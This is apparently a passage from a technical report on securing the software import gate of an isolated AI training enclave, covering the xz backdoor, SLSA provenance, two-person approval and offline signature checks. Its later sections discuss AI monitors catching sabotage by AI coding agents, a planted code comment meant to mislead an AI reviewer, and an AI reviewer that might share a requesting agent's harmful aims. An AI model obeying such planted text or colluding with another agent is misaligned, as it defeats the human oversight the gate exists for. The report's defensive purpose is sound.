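| Software bill of materials | Correct, with no new component |

Collin confirms in his statement, *xz backdoor*, that Tan created and signed the bad archives. A gate that had pinned Collin's key would have flagged the change of signer in March 2023, but when asked, Collin would have vouched for Tan in good faith.

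The lack of provenance would not have warned staff, because they had no earlier record to compare with. Provenance could have helped if xz had already built its archives automatically from the repository, as Lins and colleagues recommend. Tan would then have had to put the trigger in the public source or the build instructions, instead of adding a script by hand. SLSA's stated protection against malicious producers of open-source software is limited to this: it can force harmful code into the open, where somebody may find it.

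A rebuild that starts from the altered archive repeats the attack, so the result matches the compromised package. This weakness is common. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 came directly from the archive that a repository host generates automatically.

Even after 29 March, staff might not have found every affected program by searching their software bills of materials. A list based on the dependencies that sshd's own developers declare would have omitted liblzma, because only the distributions' modified version loaded it.

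### Would reproducible builds have caught it?

Malka (2025), a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the backdoor could have been found by building xz from both the release archive and the repository and comparing the two libraries. The libraries were identical for a clean version, but they were also identical for the backdoored 5.6.1, so the comparison did not detect the backdoor.

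The altered script installed the backdoor only on 64-bit PC Linux, and only while building a package in Debian's or Red Hat's format, neither of which NixOS uses. When Malka set the variable that marks a Red Hat-style build, the two libraries differed, and the one from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. So this comparison could probably have caught the attack on Debian or Fedora, but not on NixOS. A gate that rebuilds software has to do so under the conditions in which its own machines will use the result.

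Others doubt that better checks on the archive would have helped. Kekalainen, a Debian developer, audited Debian's xz package in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* and concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the change. Release archives legitimately differ from the repository, and in the clean version 5.8.1 the generated configuration script alone runs to 26,434 lines. The best clue in the altered file was its serial number, which was 30 instead of 3.

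That is a good argument against expecting people to read the differences, but it doesn't apply to Malka's method, which compares the finished libraries and ignores differences that don't affect them. The method requires a package that builds identically every time, as xz did in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled, from 2017 to 2023.

Vincent Bernat raised a stronger objection in a Debian mailing-list discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), arguing that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the trigger there too. A reply in the thread suggested that somebody might then have noticed sooner, because more developers build and test from the repository than from tarballs. I think both are right. Rebuilding from the repository would have exposed the attack as Tan carried it out, but a more careful attacker would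 have adapted, at a higher risk of discovery.

This comparison is much easier for rowferry than for xz. The Python forum thread *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?* points out that archives on PyPI don't have to match the project's repository either. But a pure-Python archive usually adds only a few generated files, which staff can read.

### What SLSA's Source Track adds

Once the harmful code has to be in the repository, the gate's staff need to know how changes get in. SLSA's Source Track grades this in four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

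| Source level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its source in a version control system |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the system that hosts the source issues signed records of who changed what, and when |
| 3 | The host continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as passing tests before a change goes in |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

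At Level 4, each change must involve two trusted people, either the author and one reviewer or, if the author is an outsider, two reviewers. If the author edits the change after approval, it must be approved again. Projects may exempt trusted automated programs from these rules.

The host, or another authority with enough evidence, reports the result in a verification summary, the same kind of signed statement that the gate can issue for an archive, but about one commit. For rowferry 2.4.1 it might look like this:

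```
subject:             commit 8c41...07bf
sourceRefs:          refs/heads/main
resourceUri:         rowferry/rowferry
verifier:            the source host
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3
```

Besides the usual checks on the issuer, repository and branch, the gate's verifier has to confirm that the commit is the one in rowferry's build provenance.

The statement doesn't cover commits from before the project adopted the level, so a Level 4 branch can still contain an older backdoor. SLSA's *Source* requirements list values for the statement's level field only up to Level 3, so staff have to ask the issuer how it reports two-person review. The more detailed records behind the summary have no standard format, so a gate that reads them has to support each host separately.

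### One maintainer, or one person with two accounts

A project with one maintainer can't reach Level 4, because nobody else can approve a change. Many small libraries have only one maintainer, as xz did until the attacker became its second.

A two-person rule would have made Tan's attack somewhat harder. Kekalainen found that the commit with the disguised test files never went through a review. Under SLSA Level 4, Collin would have had to approve it. SLSA calls for the host to show reviewers changes in a form they can understand, but no display could have made those files understandable, and Collin had good reason to expect such files in that folder.

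Other steps in the attack already involved two people. Collin reworked Hans Jansen's feature and Tan merged it, which is roughly what Level 4 asks for. In late February 2024, Tan disabled xz's support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, by putting a subtle typo in the code that checks for it. Collin is recorded as the committer of that change, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo.

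An attacker can also supply the second reviewer. If Tan had persuaded Collin to make Hans Jansen a maintainer as well, the two accounts could have approved each other's changes. Under SLSA, projects are supposed to make sure that nobody controls two accounts with review rights, but the hosting platform can only confirm that the accounts are different. Lins and colleagues suggest checking a person's legal identity before promotion, and Debian's developers already meet in person to check each other's identity documents. Such checks make fake accomplices harder to create, but an intelligence service can supply real people with genuine documents.

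SLSA states that it doesn't address two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a change written to look harmless. In each case, the gate would receive a genuine Level 4 statement about a malicious commit.

### How often do reviewers notice?

As an experiment in 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel's developers a few patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce new ones. When the experiment became widely known in April 2021, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

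The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported that developers had rejected or ignored every flawed patch in the experiment. The sample was too small to give a detection rate. Volunteers then rechecked 435 of the university's other commits, which reviewers had already accepted. They found 39 that needed correcting and 25 more that others had since corrected, so about one in seven had been faulty, apparently through honest mistakes.

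Reviewers also missed many vulnerabilities in controlled studies. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't reliably better. Braz and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them professional developers, code that failed to check its input properly. Sixty of them could not find the vulnerability even after a warning that the code had one. In a 2022 experiment by the same group, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw, but adding a checklist did not clearly help further.

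These flaws were ordinary mistakes. Reviewers would probably do worse against an attacker who had spent months disguising a flaw. The easiest improvement to the gate is to tell reviewers to look for a planted flaw, not just to check the code.

AI models can read every change, which people rarely have time to do. In *BinaryAudit*, a test that the software company Quesma published in February 2026, models searched compiled programs for planted backdoors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them, and many models raised false alarms on clean programs. Current models would probably do better on rowferry, because they are much stronger and its Python is easier to read than compiled code.

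Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute got better results in *Async Control* (2025), where AI monitors looked for sabotage by AI programming agents. The monitors missed 6% of the sabotage while wrongly flagging 1% of honest work. At that rate, a gate that imports 500 releases a month would produce about five false alarms, a manageable number to investigate. But these monitors had a record of the agent's work, while monitors at the gate would have only the finished change. An outside attacker can also test disguised code against the same commercial models before publishing it.

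An AI reviewer is therefore useful as an extra check on software bound for the enclave. A warning from it is a reason to hold a release, but releases it doesn't flag still need human review.

### What the gate's staff can still do

Staff can read what changed between the release they have and the one they are importing. If rowferry 2.4.1 changes 300 lines, one person can read them in an afternoon. A program can list any new binary files, which a person can't judge by reading. Kekalainen suggests giving a language model the comparison of two releases and asking it to find suspicious changes, but doesn't report how well that works.

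The staff can also delete test data before building anything. This would have stopped the xz backdoor, because the altered script had to find the hidden code in the test files. Kekalainen defends test data because it catches real bugs. The staff should therefore still run the tests, but in a separate copy that never goes into the cluster.

Organizations can reduce the work of reviewing code by sharing their audits. Cargo Vet, a tool for the Rust language, checks a project's dependencies against a list of versions that trusted people have audited. AI companies that use the same libraries could exchange such lists, as long as each decides whose audits to accept. They could also pay for a second maintainer at small projects they depend on. Lins and colleagues argue that maintainers with enough money and time are harder to bribe and less likely to hand sensitive work to a stranger.

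An environment with fewer dependencies relies on fewer maintainers. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first backdoored release, a developer proposed, for reasons unrelated to the attack, that systemd's library stop loading liblzma at startup. The change would have stopped the backdoor from reaching sshd, and Cox reports speculation that the proposal made the attacker hurry. Since the attack, systemd has continued to cut its dependencies, according to Przymus and Durieux. Before admitting rowferry, staff could ask whether the training team needs it or only a 200-line function that an engineer could write and a colleague could check.

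A short wait before admission would not have helped with xz, because the backdoor went unnoticed for 33 days.

The remaining protection is to limit what the code can reach. Liblzma ran inside sshd with all of that program's permissions, although it was needed only for compression. Lins and colleagues recommend running such libraries in a separate process with few permissions, as web browsers do with the code that draws pages. This makes programs somewhat slower and takes a good deal of programming work, because the separation has to be designed for each program.

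In the enclave, rowferry could run in a process that can read the training data and pass batches to the trainer, but has no access to the weights, the network or any credentials. A malicious release could still alter the batches. To detect that, the trainer could record a digest of each batch it receives, and staff could later rebuild a random sample of batches with their own simple, slow loader. If rowferry assembles batches in a predictable order, the digests of unaltered batches should match. The sample has to come from the real run because rowferry, like the xz backdoor, could work normally whenever it detects a test.

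## What does a second person's approval add?

An insider on the gate's staff can approve rowferry 2.4.1 regardless of the evidence. If two people must approve each file, that insider needs an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't look closely. Careless colleagues are much easier to find than accomplices, so the value of a two-person rule depends mostly on how the two people work.

### One transfer request

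The engineer who wants rowferry starts by filling in a transfer request. Government offices have used such forms for years. WHS's *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), a Pentagon form, asks for the subject of the transfer, the networks at each end, the reason, and the effect of a refusal. The requester, a supervisor and the person responsible for the transfer all sign it, and the office denies any request without a written justification. The form's section on moving data between networks covers only moves from a higher classification to a lower one, but the same questions suit software on its way in:

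```
request:         3127
file:            rowferry-2.4.1.tar.gz, sha256 5d0c...e91a
route:           staging area to enclave package store
reason:          2.4.0 crashes when a data file is empty
if refused:      stay on 2.4.0 and remove empty files by hand
also needs:      columnkit 3.1.2 (request 3125)
                 quickhash 0.0.4 (request 3126)
evidence:        signature bundle, provenance record,
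                 rebuild comparison, component list,
                 source changes since 2.4.0
requested by:    engineer, training team
need confirmed:  engineer's supervisor
approvals:       0 of 2
```

The "if refused" line shows approvers the consequences of a delay. Here they are minor, so an approver with doubts about quickhash can hold the request without stopping anyone's work. The gate's program attaches the evidence, because a dishonest engineer could otherwise attach the records of a different file.

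Two members of the gate's staff then examine the request separately. Each confirms with the engineer that rowferry/rowferry is the intended project, reads the evidence and the source changes, and writes down what they checked. If both approve, a transfer agent, the person authorised to move files between the networks, carries the archive in. Either approver alone can hold the request, because staff can easily reverse a mistaken hold.

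### Keeping one person out of both roles

A written ban on approving one's own request does little if the software permits it. NIST has a control for this, AC-5, on separation of duties. According to Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, it includes making sure that the staff who administer access controls don't also administer the audit records. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, applies the same principle to decisions about components entering an organisation. A gate could enforce it with five rules:

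- The system ties each approval to a person in the staff register, not to an account, so an engineer with a second login can't approve their own request.
- Each approver signs the archive's digest with a key on their own hardware device. If anyone changes the archive afterwards, neither signature matches it.
- Machines in the enclave install a file only if it has valid signatures from two people on the list of approvers. A thief who steals one key can't admit anything.
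- Adding a name to that list also takes two people. Otherwise an administrator could invent a colleague and sign as both.
- The system picks the approvers at random after the engineer has submitted the request.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest split knowledge, in which no one person holds a whole key. In the simplest version, one person gets a random number r and another gets the key minus r, and neither number alone reveals anything about the key. But the two have to combine their numbers to use the key, so an attacker who controls the machine where they do this gets the whole key. Requiring two separate signatures avoids this problem.

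Random selection stops an engineer from picking an approver who approves requests without reading them. If one of 12 approvers does this, a random pair includes that person in one request out of six, while an engineer with a free choice could include them every time.

Drawing the two approvers at random also makes collusion harder. Twelve approvers form 66 possible pairs, so two corrupt approvers would receive any given request together once in 66 times. At 500 requests a month, though, they would receive seven or eight together. The system has to fix the archive's digest before it draws the pair, and send a withdrawn and resubmitted request back to the same two people. Otherwise, an accomplice on the training team could keep resubmitting a request until the system drew the two corrupt approvers.

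### What the official rules require

NIST's control for two-person approval is AC-3(2), dual authorization. Each organisation decides which commands and actions need two authorised people. NIST advises rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and considering the risks of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. Software entry checks face a similar problem when an urgent security fix arrives at night. Paying enough approvers to be on call is safer than letting one person override the rule.

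Thiergart and colleagues apply two-person control mainly to operations on protected models and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one custodian with the highest level of vetting must take part in any operation on the weights. They consider the rule especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. Their draft lets organisations decide whether admitting software needs two people. Admitting software to an enclave should also require two people, since the software will run beside the weights. For incoming data, the draft requires human review only of what automated screening has quarantined, and organisations may review all of it or a sample.

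Australia's rules are also stricter about exports than manual imports. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), a trustworthy source, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, must review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Staff must scan manual imports for malicious and active content, but the data needs a review only if it fails a check.

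The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors that handle classified information. Its *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* page distinguishes dual authorization from two-person integrity. Under dual authorization, a data transfer agent moves the data, and only the security manager or a designated representative can switch on permission to use removable media. Under two-person integrity, two authorized people stay in the room throughout the process. DCSA's process manual requires two-person integrity only for transfers from a higher classification to a lower one.

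A 2019 manual from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, requires contractors to name transfer agents in writing and train them in reviewing data, approved file formats and logging. The agency's *RMF FAQ* (2018) treats anyone who transfers data as a privileged user, even if they only bring data in. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), a manager signs to request the appointment, the agent signs to accept responsibility, and a security manager or officer signs to certify the agent's knowledge. The form warns about classified information getting out but does not mention malicious code getting in.

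US military networks also restrict writing to removable media. Under STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), inspectors on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, check that machines can't write to removable media by default and that the security manager keeps a list of everyone approved to transfer data out. Department of the Air Force's *Computer Security* (2024) bans writing to removable media without a waiver and requires a virus scan of approved media before use.

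### Why exports have the stricter rule

The restriction on SIPRNet dates from an order of 27 November 2010. ITA's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, a notice about the order, explained that people routinely used removable media for unauthorised transfers on classified networks, and that insiders could exploit this. The day after the order, WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied from the network.

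There are good reasons to treat exports more strictly than imports. Nobody can take back a leaked document. A reviewer who knows what is classified can often recognise a secret by reading it, but few people can recognise malware that way, so a scanner seemed the better check for imports. Malware inside an isolated network also has trouble sending anything out.

But imports have also done serious damage. In 2008 the Agent.btz worm got into classified US military networks on a USB drive, and the Pentagon banned such drives for over a year. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

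In a training cluster, a cap on outbound data slows theft, but nothing similar limits what a malicious data loader can do to a model. A scanner mostly recognises malware that somebody has already reported, and it would have passed the xz backdoor in early March 2024. There is therefore good reason to require a review and a signature before software enters the enclave. Training data has far too many files to check each one this way.

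The Australian guidelines also describe a good log, which records who authorised each transfer, what moved, where from and to, when, why and how. Every month, staff have to check the whole log for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, and part of it for others. At a gate, the person who checks the log shouldn't be an approver. They could look for approvals that took only a few seconds, or for an approver who has never held a request.

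### What two people can and can't stop

A two-person rule works well against an insider acting alone or a thief who has taken over one approver's account, because one signature isn't enough to admit software. The second approver also catches honest mistakes, such as a request for a lookalike package or a request to admit a library to the enclave when the engineer only needs it for an experiment.

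A second person's approval adds less protection if both approvers depend on the same screen. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed several people to approve each transfer. The thieves had altered the web page the signers used to review transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer and signed a different one. Approvers at the gate should compute the archive's digest on separate machines, and each should compare it with the digest shown on their own signing device.

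A second approval does little against malware that neither approver can detect. Two approvers who relied on valid signatures would have passed both xz 5.6.1 and TanStack's malicious packages, and a third with the same evidence would probably have passed them too.

### How much two reviewers catch

Some assumed figures show how the two reviewers' habits change the result. Suppose that one reviewer approves 30% of bad requests. If two reviewers judge separately, a bad request gets through only if both miss it:

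```
0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
```

Now suppose that the second reviewer copies the first one's decision half the time and judges separately otherwise. Once the first has missed a bad request, the second misses it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65:

```
0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195
```

The second reviewer now removes about a third of the risk, compared with 70% if the two judge separately. The first reviewer may also become less careful, expecting a colleague to catch any mistakes. The table adds that case and two others.

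| Assumption | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two reviewers who judge separately | 9% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 19.5% |
| The same, and the first now misses 45% | 29.3% |
| Two separate reviewers, but nobody could detect 20% of bad requests | 21.3% |
| Two reviewers who each check half of the evidence | 30% |

In the fourth row, two reviewers do hardly better than one careful person. In the fifth row, each reviewer still misses 30% overall, consisting of the 20% that nobody could detect and one in eight of the rest. A second reviewer can reduce only the misses among the rest, and a third would lower the combined miss rate only to about 20.2%.

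The last row assumes that one approver reads only the provenance evidence and the other only the source changes. Dividing the work saves time, but then only one person can spot a warning sign in the source changes. Each approver should therefore review both, perhaps in a different order.

### Evidence from nurses and visual searches

Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Only 36 of those, or 1%, were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had worked out. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

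Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose without having to (odds ratio 0.71). They may have paid more attention when they had decided for themselves that a dose needed care. The study was observational, so other differences between the doses could explain this result. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

A small randomised trial gave more encouraging results. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted two errors. When one nurse checked, 9% caught a wrong dose and 54% caught a wrong vial. With a double check, 33% and 100% did. Nurses can spot a wrong vial from its label, but they have to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. Subtle malicious code is more like the wrong dose, which two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed.

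Bad requests are also rare, which makes them harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Approvers at a gate might see one bad request in a thousand, so they may miss more than the 30% assumed above.

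Similar habits probably affect people who supervise AI agents. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who clicks "yes" that often has little reason to read the next request closely.

The gate's staff can apply these findings easily. The system should hide each approver's decision and notes until the other has decided, and ask approvers to enter facts instead of ticking a box. For example, each could type in the repository's address from the project's documentation, and the system could compare it with the provenance record.

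Managers can also plant test requests with known faults. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep noticing rare ones. Airport security staff already see artificial threats on their X-ray screens. Planting requests for lookalikes of rowferry would let managers measure how many bad requests the approvers miss, instead of assuming 30%. The file behind a test request must be harmless, and the system must block it from entering the enclave even if both approvers accept it.

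### When requests multiply

If 500 requests arrive each month and two people spend half an hour on each, reviews take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and an agent that writes code can also ask for new libraries much faster than an engineer would. If requests rise to 5,000 and the staff stays the same, each approver has three minutes per request, which isn't enough to read 300 changed lines.

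Reviewing only a sample saves time but can miss an isolated problem. For large human-readable documents leaving a classified system, an older US rule from DSS let reviewers read as little as 20%. If a document has one secret on one page, a reviewer who reads a random fifth of the pages has an 80% chance of missing it. A sample can show whether a scanner generally works, which is how Thiergart and colleagues would use it for quarantined data, but it is a poor way to find the one bad line in rowferry.

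A better way to cope is to send people fewer requests. Automatic checks can refuse a file with the wrong digest before anyone sees it. The training team can ask for routine updates once a month, so that approvers review one larger set of changes and skip the versions in between. Automatic checks may be enough in the outer network, where the SL5 draft already allows confined experiments to run code without full human review, so the two approvers should spend their time on the enclave.

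### Can an AI model be the second person?

An AI reviewer would tend to make different mistakes from a person, so a person and an AI reviewer together might catch more problems than two people who copy each other.

The official rules differ on whether a model's approval would count. AC-3(2) calls for two authorised individuals, which normally means two people. Since September 2026 the Australian guidelines have limited the trustworthy sources for exports to people and systems that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised, so software can be a trustworthy source. The same guidelines hold human users accountable for the transfers they perform, and a model cannot be held accountable in that way.

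The larger problem, which Thiergart and colleagues warn about, is code written to mislead the model. For example, an attacker could use a comment in rowferry to tell the model that the security team has already cleared a certain file. A person would find such a comment suspicious, but a model might act on it.

Using a second model only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two copies of one model would share wrong answers even more often, so they should count as one reviewer.

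An AI reviewer can do harm even without a vote. Suppose that the attacker has fooled it, that the two human approvers see its favourable report first, and that each of them copies it half the time. Each now misses 65% of such requests, and both miss 42%:

```
(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)² ≈ 0.42
```

Without the AI reviewer, the figure was 9%. If the system hides the AI's report until both people have decided, the figure would stay at 9% when the attacker has fooled the AI, and would fall to 2.7% when the attacker hasn't and the AI independently misses 30%. For software bound for the enclave, an AI reviewer should therefore be able to hold a request but not approve one, and it should report last. If it objects after two people have approved, a third person should decide.

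When an AI agent files the request, the approval rules also have to specify who counts as the requester. The simplest rule is to count the person who runs the agent, so that person can't approve the request. The AI reviewer shouldn't be a copy of the agent's model, because if the agent were trying to bring in a harmful package, the reviewer might share its aims. The person who runs the agent shouldn't control the reviewer's instructions either, because changing them could stop the reviewer from objecting.

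## How does a gate run these checks without an internet connection?

The gate runs most of its checks before rowferry 2.4.1 enters the isolated network, in a staging area that has an internet connection. Machines inside the network verify only the gate's own signatures, using keys they already have. The machine that downloads files from the internet is the easiest part of the gate to attack, so it shouldn't hold the gate's signing key. The key should be kept on a second machine that never goes online, and that machine has to do the checking using only what staff carry to it.

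Thiergart and colleagues require incoming data that fails screening to stay in the staging area. This rule works equally well for software.

### From download to installation

Call the connected machine the fetcher and the offline one the checker. Rowferry 2.4.1 then takes this route:

1. *Fetch.* The fetcher downloads the archive, its signature bundle, its provenance record, the source at the recorded commit, and the two dependencies that changed, columnkit 3.1.2 and quickhash 0.0.4. It saves these files without installing any of them, because code like LiteLLM's malware runs on installation.
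2. *Check the bytes.* The staff carry everything to the checker, which computes the archive's digest and verifies the signature, the certificate and the log proof.
3. *Check the provenance.* The checker compares the repository, workflow, tag and build platform with the values the staff recorded for earlier releases.
4. *Rebuild.* A third machine, with no connection and no credentials, packs the source again with an unrelated tool and compares the contents. This comes after the cheap checks because a build can run the project's own code.
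5. *Compare components.* The checker lists what changed since 2.4.0, and somebody finds out why rowferry now needs quickhash.
6. *Wait.* The file stays in staging for a fixed period. The fetcher then looks for any news about it.
7. *Approve.* Two people review the evidence separately, and each signs the archive's digest.
8. *Sign.* The checker computes the digest once more. If it equals the one both approvers signed, the checker issues a verification summary under the gate's key.
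9. *Install.* A transfer agent carries the archive, the summary and the approvers' signatures inside. Each machine that installs rowferry computes the digest itself and verifies all three signatures.

Every step identifies the file by its digest, 5d0c...e91a, not just by the name "rowferry 2.4.1". Otherwise an attacker could wait for the staff to approve a legitimate file, then replace it before the checker signs.

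| What goes wrong | Possible innocent cause | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The digest differs from the published one | A damaged download | Fetches again over another connection, and refuses the file if the digest still differs |
| The signature or log proof fails | Outdated Sigstore keys on the checker | Updates the keys and repeats the check, then refuses |
| Provenance is missing or names another workflow | The project changed its build | Quarantines the release while staff ask the maintainers |
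| The rebuild differs | Different tool versions | Holds the release until somebody has explained every difference in the code |
| Nobody can explain a new component | Poor release notes | Holds the release and keeps 2.4.0 |
| PyPI removes the release during the wait | The maintainers found an ordinary bug | Refuses it and searches for related files already inside |
| An approver objects | A misunderstanding | Holds the release |
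| The digest at signing isn't the approved one | Hardly any | Refuses the file and treats the staging area as compromised |

The staff keep the software they refuse, since a malicious file is useful evidence. They also keep the software they admit, along with its dependencies and build tools, because it may later disappear from the registry. SLSA lists the case of mimemagic, a package whose producer removed it from the registry without warning.

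### What a stored bundle can still show

GitHub documents how to verify offline the attestations its build service produces. On a connected machine, staff download the attestation bundle and a trusted root file, which holds the public keys of the Sigstore services. They carry both files into the secure environment with the artifact and GitHub's command-line program, and the program verifies the attestations there without a connection.

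A gate can check the log proof offline because the check needs only some hashing and the log's public key. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* explains that some older signatures carry a signed promise from the log instead of a full proof. The gate can check that promise offline too, but it must then trust that the entry was added to the log, so staff should prefer bundles with the full proof.

A stored bundle doesn't show whether, since it was made, Sigstore has revoked a key, a monitor has raised an alarm about rowferry's signing identity, or PyPI has withdrawn the release. According to GitHub, Sigstore's services replace their keys a few times a year, and a checker with an outdated trusted root file rejects legitimate releases signed with a new key. The file also has no built-in expiry date, so the checker keeps accepting a revoked key until someone brings in a newer file. GitHub advises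 making a new one whenever new signed material goes in.

Repository names have the same weakness. Offline, GitHub's program compares the expected name only with the name in the signing certificate, so it can't detect whether another project has since taken that name. Staff can look up the repository's permanent number online and compare it with the number in the certificate. The flaw that Bloom Security found in npm was a failure to check this number.

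The fetcher can therefore send the checker a short report with each release:

```
looked up:            5 December, 09:10 UTC
repository number:    same as for 2.4.0
build run 7120:       succeeded
PyPI:                 2.4.1 still available, same digest
security advisories:  none for rowferry, columnkit or quickhash
log:                  no unexplained entries for rowferry's identity
Sigstore keys:        version 10, fetched today
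```

The keys are the only part of this report that the checker can verify without trusting the fetcher. An attacker who controls the fetcher can write "none" on every line. Using two fetchers on unrelated connections, with different administrators, makes this harder, and the checker can hold any release on which they disagree.

The keys must reach the gate by a separate, trusted route. Anyone can run a copy of Sigstore, so a valid signature means little unless the gate checks that it came from the expected copy. Sigstore advises obtaining the keys separately from the artifact and from the service being checked, since a compromised certificate authority would hand out the attacker's key.

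### How TUF handles stale and rolled-back records

Sigstore distributes its trusted root file through The Update Framework (TUF), the update design whose signatures from several keys came up earlier. The Update Framework's specification uses four kinds of signed file, each with a version number and an expiry date:

| File | Contents | Where the signing keys stay |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign the other files | Offline |
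| Targets | The digest and size of each file on offer | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Online, because a program signs it often |

In a *rollback attack*, someone gives the verifier files older than those it has already accepted. For example, if Sigstore revoked a stolen key in version 10 of its root file, the thief might supply version 9. The verifier records the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

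In a *freeze attack*, someone keeps supplying the same files so that the verifier never learns about newer ones. Version numbers don't help because they never decrease, but expiry dates do, since the old files eventually become invalid and the verifier stops. The Update Framework's *Security* states the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

By design, an air-gapped checker receives no new files between deliveries. It can't distinguish an attacker who withholds files from a colleague who forgot to bring them, but it doesn't need to, because it refuses new software in both cases until someone brings current files.

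When the checker has missed several updates, it works through them in order. Suppose it holds root version 7 and the current version is 10. The staff bring versions 8, 9 and 10. The checker accepts version 8 only if enough of version 7's keys and enough of version 8's own keys signed it. If version 7 requires two signatures and version 8 requires three, it needs two from version 7's keys and three from version 8's. The checker treats 9 and 10 the same way and checks the expiry date only on the last. An attacker can't pass off a false version 8 without stealing enough of version 7's keys. But someone who steals enough of version 10's keys can sign a false version 11, which is why the root keys stay offline.

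The first root file has to arrive by some other trusted route. Sigstore's developers signed theirs in a publicly documented ceremony. An insider who sets the checker's clock back a year can make the checker accept expired files, so two people should be present whenever anyone changes the clock.

If these files expire weekly, someone has to deliver new ones every week, including holidays, but a longer expiry period gives a freeze attack more time to hide a revocation. Red Hat's version of the Sigstore services gives all of these files 52 weeks by default, which would let an attack hide a revocation for up to a year. Red Hat recommends a shorter period. Two weeks seems reasonable for a gate that handles requests every day, since its staff are already making deliveries. A plain trusted root file has no expiry date, so staff have to set the limit in the checker's own rules.

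The threat that regular re-signing addresses is much less remote at a gate than on an ordinary computer, because all information reaches a gate by one route. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design because it addresses a narrow threat. That is a fair complaint for an ordinary computer with several routes to the internet.

Sigstore's developers have struggled with the same balance. In a GitHub discussion, they explained that an early client deliberately skipped some updates because users didn't want to refresh their roots constantly. They recommended that air-gapped sites manage their own updates. According to another GitHub discussion, the drawback of skipping updates is that a client with a stored timestamp file would not detect that a compromised key had been replaced until that file expired.

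### Running a private copy

Some organisations run their own signing services inside the isolated network for software they build there. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes doing this for container images. Petrov got the certificate authority and the log working without major trouble, but distributing the keys was harder.

One TUF server he considered created new keys each time it restarted, and several copies of it could each end up with a separate trust root. He chose a different server, but its own tool recorded digests with an algorithm that Sigstore's client didn't accept, so he had to register the files another way. Kyverno, the program that checks images before they run, then verified the whole chain of TUF files but got no keys, because its older TUF library didn't look in the part of the repository that listed them. Images could not start until he contributed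 a fix.

Kyverno failed safely, since it blocked good software and admitted nothing bad. But a gate that blocks everything creates pressure to switch it off, so staff should test a change of keys on a spare system before relying on it.

For software from outside, the gate doesn't need a private Sigstore. Sigstore's short-lived certificates are useful when thousands of developers would otherwise have to guard their own keys. A gate has one signing key and perhaps a dozen approvers, whose public keys fit in one small file.

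### Making machines refuse everything else

The gate's signature protects the cluster only if the machines inside check it. Otherwise an engineer with a USB drive can install software that never passed through the gate. Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* argues that an agreed procedure is only as strong as the least secure path into the system, and that an engineer who deploys by hand during a night-time incident will bypass it.

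Google has enforced such a rule in its own data centres for years. Its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check inside Borg, the system that runs the company's software. When someone submits a job, Borg's controller compares it with the policy for that service. Only a job that passes receives the certificate it needs to prove its identity to other services. By default, the program must trace back to source code in the company's repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it. Changes to the settings go through the same review.

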